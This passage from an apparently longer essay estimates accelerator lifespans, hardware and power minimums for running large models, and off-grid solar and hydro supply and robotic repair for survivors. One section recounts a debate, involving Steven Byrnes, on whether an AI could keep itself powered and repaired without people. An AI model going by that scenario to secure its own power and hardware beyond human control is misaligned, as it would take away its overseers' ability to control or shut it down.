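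Blue Waters used the same model of GPU, mostly from the same manufacturing batch, but replaced only 123 of its 4,228 GPUs, or under 3%, in eight years. Failures became somewhat more common in later years, even after the GPUs' workload fell, so Bode and colleagues attribute the increase to age. They don't explain why Titan did so much worse. The air in the two buildings may have differed, which could matter because silver sulphide forms when sulphur compounds reach silver. The heat and workload may also have differed.

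The comparison suggests that the lifespan of today's accelerators is hard to predict. A cheap part outside the chip caused a wave of failures after three years of reliable operation, while the same hardware in another building was mostly unaffected. If some part of a widely used accelerator has a similar weakness, millions of them could fail at around the same age.

### Newer accelerators at Meta

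Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3 on 16,384 H100 accelerators. Over 54 days the run had 419 unexpected interruptions, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) attributes 58.7% of them to GPU problems. Within that share, *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) lists GPU faults at 30.1% of all interruptions and memory faults at 17.2%. Those two categories amount to about 8 failures per 100 accelerators a year, or about 10 if every GPU problem is counted. A middle figure of 9 is reasonable, but it counts interruptions, so it probably includes some accelerators that worked again after a reset.

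*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports later data from a repeated Meta training job on about 32,000 GPUs. The job had 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers. Memory stacks had become the leading cause, at 22.9% of interruptions. Faulty GPU computation had fallen from first place to fourth, at 7.4%, because Meta had fixed specific faults and removed faulty GPUs. Cooling caused only 0.3%. Assuming the usual eight GPUs per server, there were about 3.3 faults in GPUs and their memory per 100 GPUs a year.

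Memory failures were prominent in Meta's result, but Cui and colleagues found that GPU memory on Delta was more than 30 times as reliable as the rest of the GPU. They left out the largest category of memory errors because so few GPUs had produced them. Delta's GPUs were also busy only 40 to 50% of the time, and many used ordinary memory instead of HBM. Meta's result is probably the better guide for heavily used accelerators with HBM.

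New models of accelerator often become more reliable in their first years as engineers find their faults. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) reports that Meta's training-failure rate on AMD's MI350X more than halved from its peak after engineers dealt with memory problems and silent errors. Engineers often draw failure rates over time as a "bathtub curve", which starts high as weak units fail, stays low for years and rises again as parts wear out. Nearly all the data on accelerators like the H100 come from the early part of this curve.

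These failure rates are a serious problem in training, where one fault can stop thousands of machines, but they matter much less to someone running a single server. At Meta's rate, a fault would interrupt that server about once every 14 months, and many of these faults would need only a restart.

Silent errors are more worrying because a faulty accelerator can keep running while giving wrong results. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions to seven servers, and finding the cause took several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of 2 trillion jumped by more than 10 million. Survivors with old hardware should regularly run the saved test prompts and compare the answers, even if every machine appears healthy.

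### Why companies replace chips that still work

A chip's physical life can outlast its economic life, because a chip may still work when its owner would make more money by replacing it. Goedecke compares NVIDIA's A100 with the newer B100, which reportedly draws twice as much power but does five times as much work. A company with a limited electricity supply would therefore gain by replacing a working A100 with a B100. After a collapse there would be no B100s to buy, so the A100 would be worth keeping.

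A V100 GPU cost $10,000 in 2018 and about $60 second-hand by March 2026, according to Cao and colleagues. Their 128 old GPUs could still run a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, but produced about 1,500 tokens (word fragments) a second, compared with about 37,000 for eight new B200s.

Replacement plans likewise tend to follow progress in chips more than breakdowns. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (Turyshev, 2026) models the upkeep of a hypothetical one-megawatt data centre in orbit. The model includes about 70 replacements a year for failed or worn-out parts and 323 to 349 for planned upgrades. These figures are assumptions, but they illustrate how far a replacement schedule can differ from a failure rate.

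Goedecke also examines a popular claim that AI GPUs last "three years at the most". He traced it to an anonymous Google employee whom an investor had quoted on social media, probably from a paid interview. He counters it with Google's statement that eight-year-old accelerators were running at full load, and a 2026 statement by the head of Amazon's cloud business that it had never retired an A100 server. These specific statements are better evidence than an anonymous guess, although company executives have reasons to make their equipment sound durable.

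Public research centres also keep GPUs longer than five to seven years. At Jean Zay, a French supercomputer, GPUs run intensively for five to six years and then do lighter work for several more, according to *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026). The study spreads the environmental impact of the computing hardware over 10 years, the cooling system over 20 and the power equipment over 25. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) says that owners can move older chips to less demanding tasks, but that extreme heat may make GPUs fail faster.

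AI Impacts' five to seven years is therefore a fair estimate of how long a company might keep an accelerator at its main job, but it is too short for the hardware's physical life, since many GPUs have lasted longer under heavy use. "Decades" is plausible for machines that people run gently and repair, but nobody has tested it. The K20X is only about 14 years old. It drew at most 235 watts, while an H100 can draw 700, packs its transistors much more tightly and has stacked memory. On present evidence, most well-cooled accelerators should last ten years, and an unknown share should last twenty.

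### What cooler running gains

In the late 1960s James Black, an engineer at Motorola, worked out how current and temperature affect electromigration. Black's equation for the typical time to failure, t, is

t = A J⁻ⁿ exp(E/kT)

J is the current density, which is the current divided by the wire's cross-sectional area. A depends on the metal and the shape of the wire, and n is usually between 1 and 2. As in the equation for ageing flash memory, E is the activation energy, k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvin. If n is 2, halving the current makes the wires last four times as long.

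For copper wires, E is roughly 0.7 to 0.9 eV. With the higher value and n = 2, wire life compares with that of a chip at 85 °C and full current as follows:

| Chip temperature | Full current | Half current |
|---|---|---|
| 85 °C | 1 | 4 |
| 75 °C | 2.3 | 9 |
| 65 °C | 5.6 | 22 |
| 55 °C | 14 | 58 |
| 45 °C | 39 | 157 |

The result depends heavily on the constants E and n. With E = 0.7 eV and n = 1, running at 55 °C and half current gives a factor of 16 instead of 58, which would still be a large improvement.

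Survivors could make an accelerator last longer by lowering its clock speed and voltage. Halving the clock speed roughly halves the current that the transistors draw as they switch. Lowering the voltage reduces the current further and slows the transistors' ageing. Halving the clock speed often cuts the chip's output by less than half, because when a model is writing text for a few users, the chip spends much of its time waiting for data from memory. The chip also produces less heat, so the fans can run more slowly.

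A steady workload should also help chips last. In large AI data centres, many accelerators start and stop together, and their power draw can jump to near its maximum in under a millisecond. According to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), these jumps strain the circuits that supply the chip, sometimes too quickly for its monitoring to detect. A small group of accelerators with a power limit well below the maximum would avoid the worst of this strain.

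However, the whole server would gain much less than the 58-fold increase in the life of its wires. Makers design chips so that electromigration rarely destroys them within about ten years, even when they run hot, so something else will often fail first, as Titan's resistor did. Heat also speeds up most other kinds of wear, so running cooler should slow them too, but probably by much smaller factors. This might double or triple a server's useful life, but that is a guess, because no one has run a large group of accelerators this way until they wore out.

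### Old computers and stored chips

Some computers have run for decades. NASA launched the Voyager 1 spacecraft in 1977, and its computers were still working in November 2023, when it began to send back unreadable data. Engineers found that one chip holding about 3% of a computer's memory had failed. They moved the affected code to other parts of the memory, and by the following spring Voyager 1 was sending usable data again. This is evidence that silicon chips can last for nearly half a century and that software can bypass a dead part. But Voyager's chips are far simpler than an accelerator, use very little power and were made with exceptional care, so they are weak evidence of how an H100 would age at 700 watts.

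Many home computers from the early 1980s still start after decades in an attic. Collectors often have to replace capacitors, clean connectors and remove old batteries that have leaked onto the circuit board. Working machines in collections are a biased sample, because people threw away many that broke.

Storing servers unpowered stops much of the wear. Without power, no current pushes atoms along a chip's wires and no voltage traps charge in its transistors. The solder also hardly moves if the room stays at a steady temperature. Corrosion continues, though, especially in damp or polluted air, and pure tin coatings can grow thin metal whiskers that cause short circuits. The start-up software also fades from its flash chips, as described above, even if all the circuits still work.

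Electrolytic capacitors can also deteriorate in storage. A thin layer of oxide insulates the two conductors inside from each other, and this layer weakens when there is no voltage across it. Switching on an old power supply at full voltage can then destroy the capacitors. Technicians avoid this by raising the voltage gradually over several hours, which rebuilds the oxide.

Modern accelerators are too new for anyone to have stored them for decades. Survivors should probably keep whole servers sealed, dry and cool, as they would flash drives. They should first drain any liquid coolant and remove the batteries. Every few years, they could open one server to test it and refresh its start-up software. If several have failed in the same way, the others need attention.

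### From a million accelerators to eight

Suppose survivors control a million accelerators, a small share of the world's stock, and run all of them. If r is the number of failures per working accelerator per year, and r never changes, the number left after t years is

N = 1,000,000 × e^(−rt)

At the failure rate in Llama 3's training run, about 9 per 100 accelerators a year (r = 0.09), half of an initial one million accelerators would fail within 7.7 years. About 67,000 would still work after 30 years and 120 after a century. After 130 years, eight would be left, enough to fill one server.

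The size of the starting stock matters little. Doubling it to two million adds only 7.7 years, because that is how long two million accelerators take to dwindle to one million. Halving the failure rate doubles the period from 130 years to 260. Survivors would therefore gain much more by looking after their accelerators than by finding more of them.

But 130 years is almost certainly too long for machines in constant use, because wear-out raises the failure rate with age. A simple way to include this is to add a second term:

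N = 1,000,000 × e^(−rt − (t/L)⁴)

L is the age by which wear-out alone would have destroyed 63% of the machines. The power of 4 means that few machines wear out at first, and then many do in a short time. The power and the values of L below are assumptions, since nobody has measured them for modern accelerators.

| Random failures per 100 a year | L | Left after 30 years | Time until eight are left |
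|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | No wear-out | 67,000 | 130 years |
| 9 | 20 years | 430 | 34 years |
| 1 | 20 years | 4,700 | 37 years |
| 9 | 40 years | 49,000 | 63 years |
| 1 | 40 years | 540,000 | 73 years |

With L at 20 years, cutting random failures from 9 to 1 per 100 extends the fleet's life by only three years, while doubling L to 40 years adds nearly 30. If cooler running really does double the time to wear-out, it would extend the fleet's life far more than preventing random failures would. Even in the table's worst case, about 61,000 accelerators still work after 20 years, which covers Davidson's couple of decades. A hidden defect like Titan's could make the outcome much worse, particularly if most of the accelerators were the same model.

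### Spares and cannibalised parts

Survivors would have little reason to run a million accelerators at once. Suppose they run eight and store the rest. If 9% of the running accelerators fail each year, and the group retires any that reach ten years of use, it needs about 1.2 replacements a year. That is roughly 120 in a century, the number in 15 eight-accelerator servers.

This assumes that stored accelerators don't age. If 2% of them fail in storage each year, a group of survivors needs to start with about 390 to cover the century. If 5% fail, the group needs about 3,600. Many data centres hold that many today, so a small group with access to a data centre is unlikely to be limited by the number of accelerators. How long they last in storage matters more, and the failure rate would probably rise as they aged.

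Swapping parts between broken servers can greatly increase the number that work. For example, 1,000 identical old servers might each have five replaceable units: the accelerators, the main board, the power supplies, the cooling and the network equipment. If each unit has an independent 50% chance of still working, only about 31 servers will have all five working. By swapping parts, people could assemble about 500 working servers. If only 10% of the accelerator units still worked, and the other units still had a 50% chance, people could assemble about 100 working servers, compared with about six without swapping.

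Blue Waters also relied on retired hardware for spare parts. Its manufacturer no longer stocked them, so it placed at the site several complete racks that other customers had retired. Bode and colleagues expected these to provide enough parts for several more years. They thought the machine's power use or ageing software would probably force its retirement before hardware failures did.

However, parts from one server may not fit another. Accelerator boards from different generations often have different connectors, and a power supply or cooling plate may suit only one model. A store of 100 identical servers could therefore be more useful than 200 of mixed types. But identical servers share any hidden defect, so a group with enough space would benefit from keeping large stocks of two or three models.

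## The least computing and electricity a model could run on

A group with plenty of spare servers may still be short of electricity. One server with eight H100 accelerators can draw about 10 kilowatts, as much as eight average American homes. Open-weight models with around a trillion parameters already run on far less power if their users accept slower answers. The power they need depends mostly on the computer's memory.

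### Why memory sets the speed

A language model writes one token at a time. For each token, the computer has to read the model's active weights from memory and do a little arithmetic with each one. In an ordinary model, all the weights are active. A mixture-of-experts model also needs enough memory to hold all its weights, but it reads only a small part of them for each token.

The reading takes much longer than the arithmetic. According to *Memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in AI inference*, an H100 can do about 3,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, but its memory delivers only about 3 trillion bytes a second. That is a thousand operations for every byte. Writing a token takes only one or two operations per byte, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), so a chip that serves one person spends nearly all its time waiting for memory.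 The upper limit on speed is therefore

tokens per second = memory bandwidth / bytes read per token

where bandwidth is the number of bytes the memory can deliver each second. Moonshot's Kimi K2 models, for example, have 32 billion active parameters, which take up 16 GB at 4 bits each. Memory that delivers 1 terabyte a second could read them about 60 times a second, so the model could write at most 60 tokens a second. At 50 GB a second, which is typical of an older home computer, the limit is about 3.

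| Where the weights are | Bandwidth (GB a second) | Most tokens a second |
|---|---|---|
| H100 accelerators | 3,350 | 209 |
| RTX 5090 gaming cards | 1,800 | 112 |
| Mac Studio desktops (M5 Ultra chip) | 1,200 | 75 |
| Nvidia DGX Spark desktops | 273 | 17 |
| Older home computer | 50 | 3 |
| Fast SSD | 7 | 0.4 |

A single H100 or gaming card can't hold the whole model, so those rows are for several cards that hold different layers and work in turn. Keeping part of the model in slower storage would make it run much more slowly. On the home computer in *Cacheable by Design?* (2026), the graphics card's memory had about 180 times the bandwidth of the SSD.

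Real machines fall short of the limit, and faster ones fall further short. Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, timed models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on four kinds of Nvidia accelerator. With one of these models and a short text, the slower L4 reached 81% of its limit and the faster H100 only 27%. The H100 reads the weights so quickly that the small fixed delay in launching each calculation takes up much of each step. Removing most of that delay made the H100 26% faster and the L4 only 3% faster. Chen also counts the model's cache of intermediate results from the conversation so far. The machine has to reread this cache for every token, so long conversations run more slowly.

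Software can matter as much as the chip. In Chen's tests, an L4 with 4-bit weights and well-tuned software took 17 milliseconds per token, while an H100 with 16-bit weights took 12, although its memory is 11 times as fast. In Tom's Hardware's *Going deep on local AI performance benchmarking with Apple’s Mac Studio*, changing the inference program and the format of the weights made one model generate text three times as fast on the same computer. With the wrong program, an RTX 5090 took about half an hour to start answering a very long prompt, according to the same site's *Benchmarking Qwen 3.8 27B on RTX 5090 and beyond*. An archive should therefore include the fastest program for each common type of machine.

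A server can also answer many people at once. It reads each weight once and uses it in every conversation, so total output rises steeply while each person waits only a little longer. Mixture-of-experts models gain less from this when there are few conversations, because different conversations use different experts and the server has to read more weights.

### What today's large models run on

SGLang's installation guide for *Kimi K2.6* specifies eight H200 accelerators or four of AMD's MI300X to run the trillion-parameter model. Much cheaper machines can serve a few users. *Achieving Cloud-Grade SLOs for Local Mixture-of-Experts Inference through CPU-GPU Hybrid Design* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes running DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, on a server with two ordinary processors and one or two gaming cards. The model's expert sub-networks stayed in ordinary memory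 and ran on the processors, while the gaming cards did the other calculations. Ordinary server memory cost about a tenth as much per gigabyte as the stacked memory in accelerators. It is also far more widespread, so survivors would find it more easily.

The graphics processor in Apple's Mac Studio, a small desktop computer, can use up to 512 GB of memory. Geerling (2025), in *1.5 TB of VRAM on Mac Studio*, linked four of these computers to run Kimi K2 Thinking, and AppleInsider's *AI calculations on Mac cluster gets a big boost* gives the speeds. Meta's Muse Spark Open needs about a terabyte of memory, or two of the largest Mac Studios, according to Engadget's *Meta built a huge open-weight AI model for Macs* (2026). *Apple und Meta machen gemeinsame Sache* gives Apple's figure for four. Kimi K3 is harder to fit, but MacStories' *The Potential of M6 and M5 Ultra for Local AI on macOS* mentions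 someone who ran it on one machine, and MindStudio's *Run Kimi K3 locally Mac Studio cluster* describes a test on four.

Hobbyists have gone further by leaving most of a model on the SSD and loading experts into memory only as needed. Willison (2026) collected their results, including one from an iPhone. The Kimi result in the table below is faster than an SSD alone would allow, probably because the laptop kept part of the model in memory.

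The oldest machine is a workstation with processors and a graphics card from around 2011, described in *A 35B Hybrid-Attention Mixture-of-Experts Model on a 6 GB 2011 GPU* (Opus and Lu, 2026). Opus and Lu removed half the experts from a 35-billion-parameter model and ran it on this workstation. No current software supports the graphics card, so they wrote their own. The card handles the prompt, and the processors generate the answer.

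| Machine | Model | Parameters | Tokens a second | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone | Qwen3.5 | 397 billion | 0.6 | Willison |
| Laptop with 128 GB of memory | Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | 1.7 | Willison |
| One Mac Studio | Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | Up to 3 | MacStories |
| Workstation from about 2011 | Qwen3.6, half its experts removed | 35 billion before removal | 8.6 | Opus and Lu |
| Four Mac Studios | Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 14.7 | MindStudio |
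| One Mac Studio | DeepSeek V3.1 | 671 billion | 21.1 | AppleInsider |
| Server with gaming cards | DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 28 | Wang and colleagues |
| Four Mac Studios | Kimi K2 Thinking | 1 trillion | 28.3 | AppleInsider |
| Four Mac Studios | Muse Spark Open | 816 billion | Over 36 | *Apple und Meta machen gemeinsame Sache* |

Most people read about 5 or 6 tokens a second, so the models in the last six results in the table write faster than a person can read. Extra machines mainly add memory, with a smaller gain in speed. Going from one Mac Studio to four made DeepSeek V3.1 only 54% faster.

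These desktops use little electricity. One drew less than 200 watts while running DeepSeek R1, according to TechRadar's *Apple Mac Studio M3 Ultra workstation can run Deepseek R1 671B*. Geerling puts the Mac Studio at under 250 watts, so four would need less than a kilowatt. Tenten's *How to Run Kimi K2.5 Locally on Mac Studio M3 Ultra* gives under 500 watts for all four, but that figure is second-hand, so it is safer to plan for a kilowatt.

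### What a superintelligent AI might need

Nobody can work out the minimum for a superintelligent AI, because nobody knows how many weights it would have, how many it would read at each step or how many steps a hard problem would take. It might not be a language model. If its ability came from thousands of copies working together, a single copy in someone's basement might be much less capable.

In an online debate about whether an AI could manage without people, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes assumed that it would need perhaps one chip or less for each human-equivalent mind, including the computing for continuous learning. Joe Carlsmith's 2020 report for the funder Open Philanthropy gives this some support. He judged that 10¹⁵ operations a second would more likely than not be enough to match the brain's abilities, and an H100 chip does about that many at 16-bit precision. But his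 plausible range ran from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷, and the top of that range would take about a hundred H100s.

Memory may be a bigger obstacle than arithmetic. The brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, the connections between its nerve cells. Storing one byte for each would take 100 TB, the combined memory of 1,250 H100 chips. A mind may not need a byte per synapse, but running one on a single chip looks optimistic unless an AI can store knowledge much more compactly than the brain does.

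Byrnes's opponent in the debate expected early systems to need far more computing, because new technologies usually start as inefficient prototypes and need many improvements to become cheap. On this view, the first superintelligent AI would run only in an AI company's data centres, where fast connections join the chips. Byrnes and his opponent could both be right, but about different years. The survivors' situation would then depend on how long before the collapse people had built the first such system, and how much smaller its successors had become.

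Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question, and less than 18 months later a newer model matched it for 0.04 cents. *The Price of Progress* (2025) and Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* both estimate a slower fall of 5- to 10-fold a year.

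If the first superintelligent AI needed 10,000 accelerators and that number fell as fast as these prices, it would fit on one accelerator after 3.6 years at 13-fold a year, or 5.7 years at 5-fold. This is probably too optimistic, because prices also fall when companies cut their profit margins, buy newer chips and serve more users at once, none of which shrinks the model. The fall in prices also slows with time, from about 75-fold a year when a model first reaches a given score to 4.7-fold two years later. A given ability also probably requires a model of some minimum size.

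Results on home computers are better evidence, because the hardware changes less. Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* reports that the best model a high-end laptop could run scored 10 on a general index of ability in May 2024 and 47 in May 2026. Much of the gain came from mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. An older 70-billion-parameter model without experts reads about 40 GB per token, while one of its successors uses only 5.1 billion of its 117 billion parameters. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* found that the best open models for a single consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier. If the same lag held for superintelligence, a collapse two years after the first system might leave versions of it on ordinary computers, provided somebody had released them.

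Developers can also train a small model on a large one's answers, a method called distillation. In January 2025 DeepSeek trained smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them written with its 671-billion-parameter R1. R1 solved 79.8% of the problems in a hard school mathematics competition, compared with 72.6% for a smaller model with 32 billion parameters and 55.5% for one with 7 billion. Small models lose more on facts than on reasoning. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li estimated in 2024 that a language model can store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, or less than 7 GB for a model with 27 billion parameters. Survivors could partly make up for the missing facts by giving the small model a digital library to search.

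Distilling a large model into a small one would be much easier before the power failed. If each of 800,000 examples had 5,000 tokens, a large model writing 28 tokens a second would need four and a half years to produce them, but a data centre could do it in hours. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on them once would take about three days on a server with eight H100s. Somebody would still have to check that the small model had kept the large one's judgement and aims as well as its test scores.

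### What slow or part-time running gives up

A slow machine gives answers as good as a fast one's if it runs the same model for the same number of steps. At 3 tokens a second, it writes about 190,000 words a day, which is the length of two fairly long books and plenty for a repair manual or a farming plan.

The delay matters more when a task requires long reasoning. If the model generates 20,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers, the user waits under 6 minutes at 60 tokens a second but nearly two hours at 3. In MindStudio's test, building a web application with Kimi K3 took the four Mac Studios about four hours instead of the usual 15 minutes or so. MindStudio sells AI software, so this is weak evidence, but a 16-fold delay is plausible when a model writes, tests and rewrites code.

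Long documents also take a long time to process. The four Mac Studios read prompts at about 238 tokens a second, so a 300-page manual of 130,000 tokens would take 9 minutes. The 2011 workstation took 37.5 seconds to read 947 tokens, and at that rate would need almost an hour and a half for the manual. Opus and Lu saved the workstation's intermediate results, which cut the time to reread a 1,871-token prompt from 78 seconds to half a second. Survivors could do the same with the manuals they use most.

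A superintelligent AI on slow hardware could diagnose a failing water pump, but it would respond too slowly to steer a robot's hand or balance a power grid from moment to moment. It would also have less time to try several approaches and compare them, and its superintelligence may depend largely on doing so. Survivors could keep a small model running for urgent questions and start the large one when they needed it.

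Running the large model only by day would save most of the cost of batteries. But daily starts and stops strain the solder, as described above, and the AI would have to pick up its work from saved notes each morning.

### How long the grid would last

Byrnes's opponent also argued that an AI without people would run out of power within about two weeks, because the grid would fail. The grid probably would fail by then, and perhaps sooner. Automatic controls match supply to demand from second to second, so the power would stay on at first if every operator left. But the bunkers that feed a coal plant's boilers often hold less than a day's coal. Gas plants need pressure in their pipelines, nuclear reactors shut down automatically when the grid's voltage or frequency strays too far, and each plant lost makes further losses more likely.

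No one has tested how long a large grid would run unattended, but the North American blackout of August 2003 gives some idea. An alarm system at an Ohio utility failed just after 2 pm, so its operators didn't notice as power lines sagged into trees and switched off. Soon after 4 pm the failure spread, and about 50 million people lost power. A grid with no operators might last longer on a mild day with no faults, but most grids would probably collapse within a day or two.

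Areas with plenty of hydropower could keep their electricity on for longer. A dam needs no fuel deliveries, and a small part of the grid could keep running for weeks if its supply and demand happened to balance when it disconnected. Even a few dozen skilled staff could keep such an area powered for years by cutting off most customers. New Zealand, which Rodriguez thinks could keep farming through a nuclear winter, gets more than half its electricity from hydropower.

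Most home solar systems would stop working if the grid failed, even in sunlight. Their inverters, which turn the panels' direct current (DC) into alternating current, copy the timing of the grid's voltage and can't set their own. Safety rules in many countries also require them to disconnect within about two seconds of a power cut, so that they don't electrocute someone repairing the line. Some homes have a battery and a different kind of inverter that can work without the grid. Elsewhere, survivors would have to rewire the panels to a charge controller and a battery. Byrnes thinks that a resourceful electrical engineer could do this with widely available parts, including car batteries, and that an AI with a robot could too. The opponent accepted that an AI with its own solar supply would escape the two-week limit.

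Ordinary car batteries would be a poor long-term choice, though, because they are made for short bursts of power, and draining them every night ruins them within months. The large battery in an electric car is much better.

### Solar power for one server

A server that draws a constant 10 kilowatts uses 240 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a day. Solar panels produce their rated power only in strong sun. Averaged over nights, clouds and seasons, a fairly typical panel produces about 15% of its rated power, a share engineers call the capacity factor. The server therefore needs 10 / 0.15, or about 67 kilowatts of panels, which is about 150 large panels with an area of 300 square metres. For a 16-hour winter night, it also needs 10 × 16 = 160 kWh of storage, about as much as the batteries of two or three electric cars hold.

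| Constant load | What it could run | Panels | Storage for 16 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 watts | One Mac Studio | 1.3 kilowatts | 3.2 kWh |
| 1 kilowatt | Four Mac Studios | 6.7 kilowatts | 16 kWh |
| 10 kilowatts | A server with eight H100s | 67 kilowatts | 160 kWh |
| 10 megawatts | A data centre with about 7,500 H100s | 67 megawatts | 160,000 kWh |

The panels on one large house could therefore power a trillion-parameter model day and night. At the other extreme, supplying 10 megawatts would take a solar farm of about a square kilometre, which survivors would struggle to maintain.

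These are minimum figures. A battery loses about a tenth of the energy that passes through it, which raises the panel capacity needed for a 10-kilowatt load to 72 kilowatts. Batteries also last longer if people never drain them completely, so 200 kWh of storage would be better than 160. Winter is a much bigger problem. In northern Germany the December capacity factor can fall to around 3%, and the server would then need over 300 kilowatts of panels. Running it through three dark days would take 720 kWh of storage. Most groups would do better to run the server less in winter.

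If they ran it for only five hours around midday, it would use 50 kWh a day. At a 15% capacity factor, 14 kilowatts of panels would be enough, and a small battery could cover passing clouds.

### How long solar equipment lasts

Solar panels last longest. Dirk Jordan and Sarah Kurtz of the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory collected nearly 2,000 measurements of how fast panels lose power, and the median was 0.5% a year. At that rate, a panel produces 86% of its original power after 30 years and 78% after 50. An installation near Lugano, Switzerland, has run since 1982, and when researchers tested it after 35 years, most of its panels produced at least 80% of their original power. Byrnes's claim that solar cells can work for 30 years is therefore well supported. The main dangers are hail, cracked seals, corroded connectors and shade from growing trees.

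Inverters fail sooner, partly because many contain capacitors that dry out, as server power supplies do. Researchers at Bern University of Applied Sciences surveyed more than a thousand inverters in Switzerland and found that by their fifteenth year, about a third had had a fault that reduced their output. Survivors may be able to avoid inverters, because many newer AI racks distribute power internally as direct current at about 50 volts, close to the voltage of common battery banks. A technician could connect the two through a fairly simple voltage regulator.

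Batteries are the weakest part. Lithium iron phosphate cells, the usual type in new home batteries, typically last 3,000 to 6,000 full cycles before their capacity falls to 80%, or 8 to 16 years at one cycle a day. They also age when nobody uses them. The fleet-tracking company Geotab found that electric-car batteries lose around 2% of their capacity a year from both kinds of ageing combined. Control electronics can fail before the cells do, and a locked battery pack may not work with another maker's charger.

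| Part | Typical life in daily use | What survivors could do when it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Solar panels | 30 to 50 years, with falling output | Add panels from other roofs |
| Inverter | 10 to 20 years | Replace its capacitors or run the server on DC |
| Lithium battery | 8 to 20 years | Combine the best cells from several packs |
| Deep-cycle lead-acid battery | 3 to 10 years | Melt and recast the lead |
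| Nickel-iron battery | 20 years or more | Top up the water and replace the electrolyte |

Lithium cells would probably perform poorly after 30 years, even if they had been stored unused. Lead-acid batteries are bulky and wear out quickly, but people made them in the nineteenth century and survivors could learn to make them again. Nickel-iron batteries waste about a third of the energy they store and are now rare. Batteries would fail long before solar panels, but the server could still run by day without them.

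### Small hydropower

A stream can supply power day and night without a battery. The power in watts is

P = 1,000 × 9.8 × Q × h × e

where Q is the flow in cubic metres a second, h is the height the water falls in metres, and e is the efficiency of the turbine and generator, often about 0.7 in a small plant. With a fall of 20 metres, 10 kilowatts takes 0.073 cubic metres, or 73 litres, a second. A large stream carries that much. For the four Mac Studios, 7 litres a second would do.

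Hydroelectric machinery is easier to replace than a solar panel. A centrifugal water pump can run backwards as a turbine, and an ordinary electric motor with suitable capacitors can serve as the generator. Some hydroelectric plants from around 1900 still generate power, after many repairs. But small plants need frequent attention, because leaves can block the intake within days in autumn and bearings wear out every few years. A dry summer may also stop the stream. Hydropower is probably the best choice for running an AI over many decades if there is a suitable site and people are there to look after the plant.

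### Power under a smoke-filled sky

In a 2007 climate model by Alan Robock and colleagues, a nuclear war that put 150 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere cut the average sunlight reaching the ground by roughly half at the worst point. The loss was greater over much of the Northern Hemisphere, and sunlight was still about a tenth below normal after ten years. Other researchers think cities would produce much less soot.

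A panel's output falls roughly in proportion to the light:

| Sunlight compared with normal | Constant load that 67 kilowatts of panels can supply | Panels needed for 10 kilowatts |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 kilowatts | 67 kilowatts |
| 50% | 5 kilowatts | 133 kilowatts |
| 25% | 2.5 kilowatts | 267 kilowatts |
| 10% | 1 kilowatt | 667 kilowatts |

Even at 10%, the panels for one H100 server could supply four Mac Studios. Survivors with many abandoned roofs nearby could also collect more panels, though they would have to keep snow off them. Cold makes panels slightly more efficient, but charging most lithium batteries below freezing damages them. Keeping the batteries in the same insulated room as the server would help, since nearly all the electricity the server uses turns into heat.

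Hydropower would suffer too. The same model predicts that average rainfall would drop by almost half, and shallow streams would freeze. A deep reservoir would do better, because water keeps flowing beneath the ice and a full lake can supply a small plant through years of poor rain.

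## Repair and scavenging with robots or human helpers

A small hydropower plant needs someone to clear leaves from its intake, and a server needs someone to clean its filters, refit loose cards and replace dead power supplies. None of this takes long, and at Meta's failure rate a server would have a fault only about once every 14 months. But the faults vary widely. *HardwareDx* (2026), which describes a system for diagnosing faults in data centres, counts more than 100 replaceable units in each machine and several possible repairs for each unit. The system works out which unit has probably failed and chooses a repair, which a technician carries out.

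A site that runs on scavenged equipment also needs a lot of work done outside the server room. The last column of this table is a judgement, because nobody has tested a robot on all the tasks in it.

| Job | Main difficulty | Could a 2026 robot do it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Restarting servers | Finding the right one | Yes |
| Cleaning filters, fans and solar panels | Roofs and tight spaces | Probably, on a tidy site |
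| Swapping cables and parts | Working among packed cables | Sometimes, and slowly |
| Soldering | Every old circuit board is different | Probably not |
| Wiring solar panels | Heavy panels, loose cable and weather | Probably not |
| Guarding the site | Stopping an intruder | It could patrol and raise an alarm |
| Fetching spares | Locked doors, stairs and rubble | Only from places it knows |

### What robots can do

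Robots are much better at moving around than at using their hands. Epoch AI's *Where autonomy works*, a review of what robots could do in early 2026, found that they already delivered food in several cities and reliably inspected equipment in remote places. In warehouses they picked up thousands of kinds of object with over 99% reliability. Most other handling and assembly was still confined to laboratories, where robots typically took 3 to 10 times as long as people. No robot had tried to connect all the cables inside a PC case. The battery maker CATL says its humanoid robots plug flexible cables into battery packs with 99% reliability, but on a production line the same connector arrives in the same place every time.

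The closest test to server repair is *Industrial Dexterity Benchmark* (He, Laufer and colleagues, 2026), from the chipmaker Analog Devices. It uses a board that imitates the front of a data-centre network switch. A robot arm had to unplug a fibre-optic cable, press its end against a cleaning pad and plug it back in. The best of six set-ups both gripped and inserted the cable in 76% of 48 trials, compared with 36% for a robot with a single camera on its wrist. Every other port on the board was empty, because the robot's two-finger gripper couldn't work among tightly packed cables.

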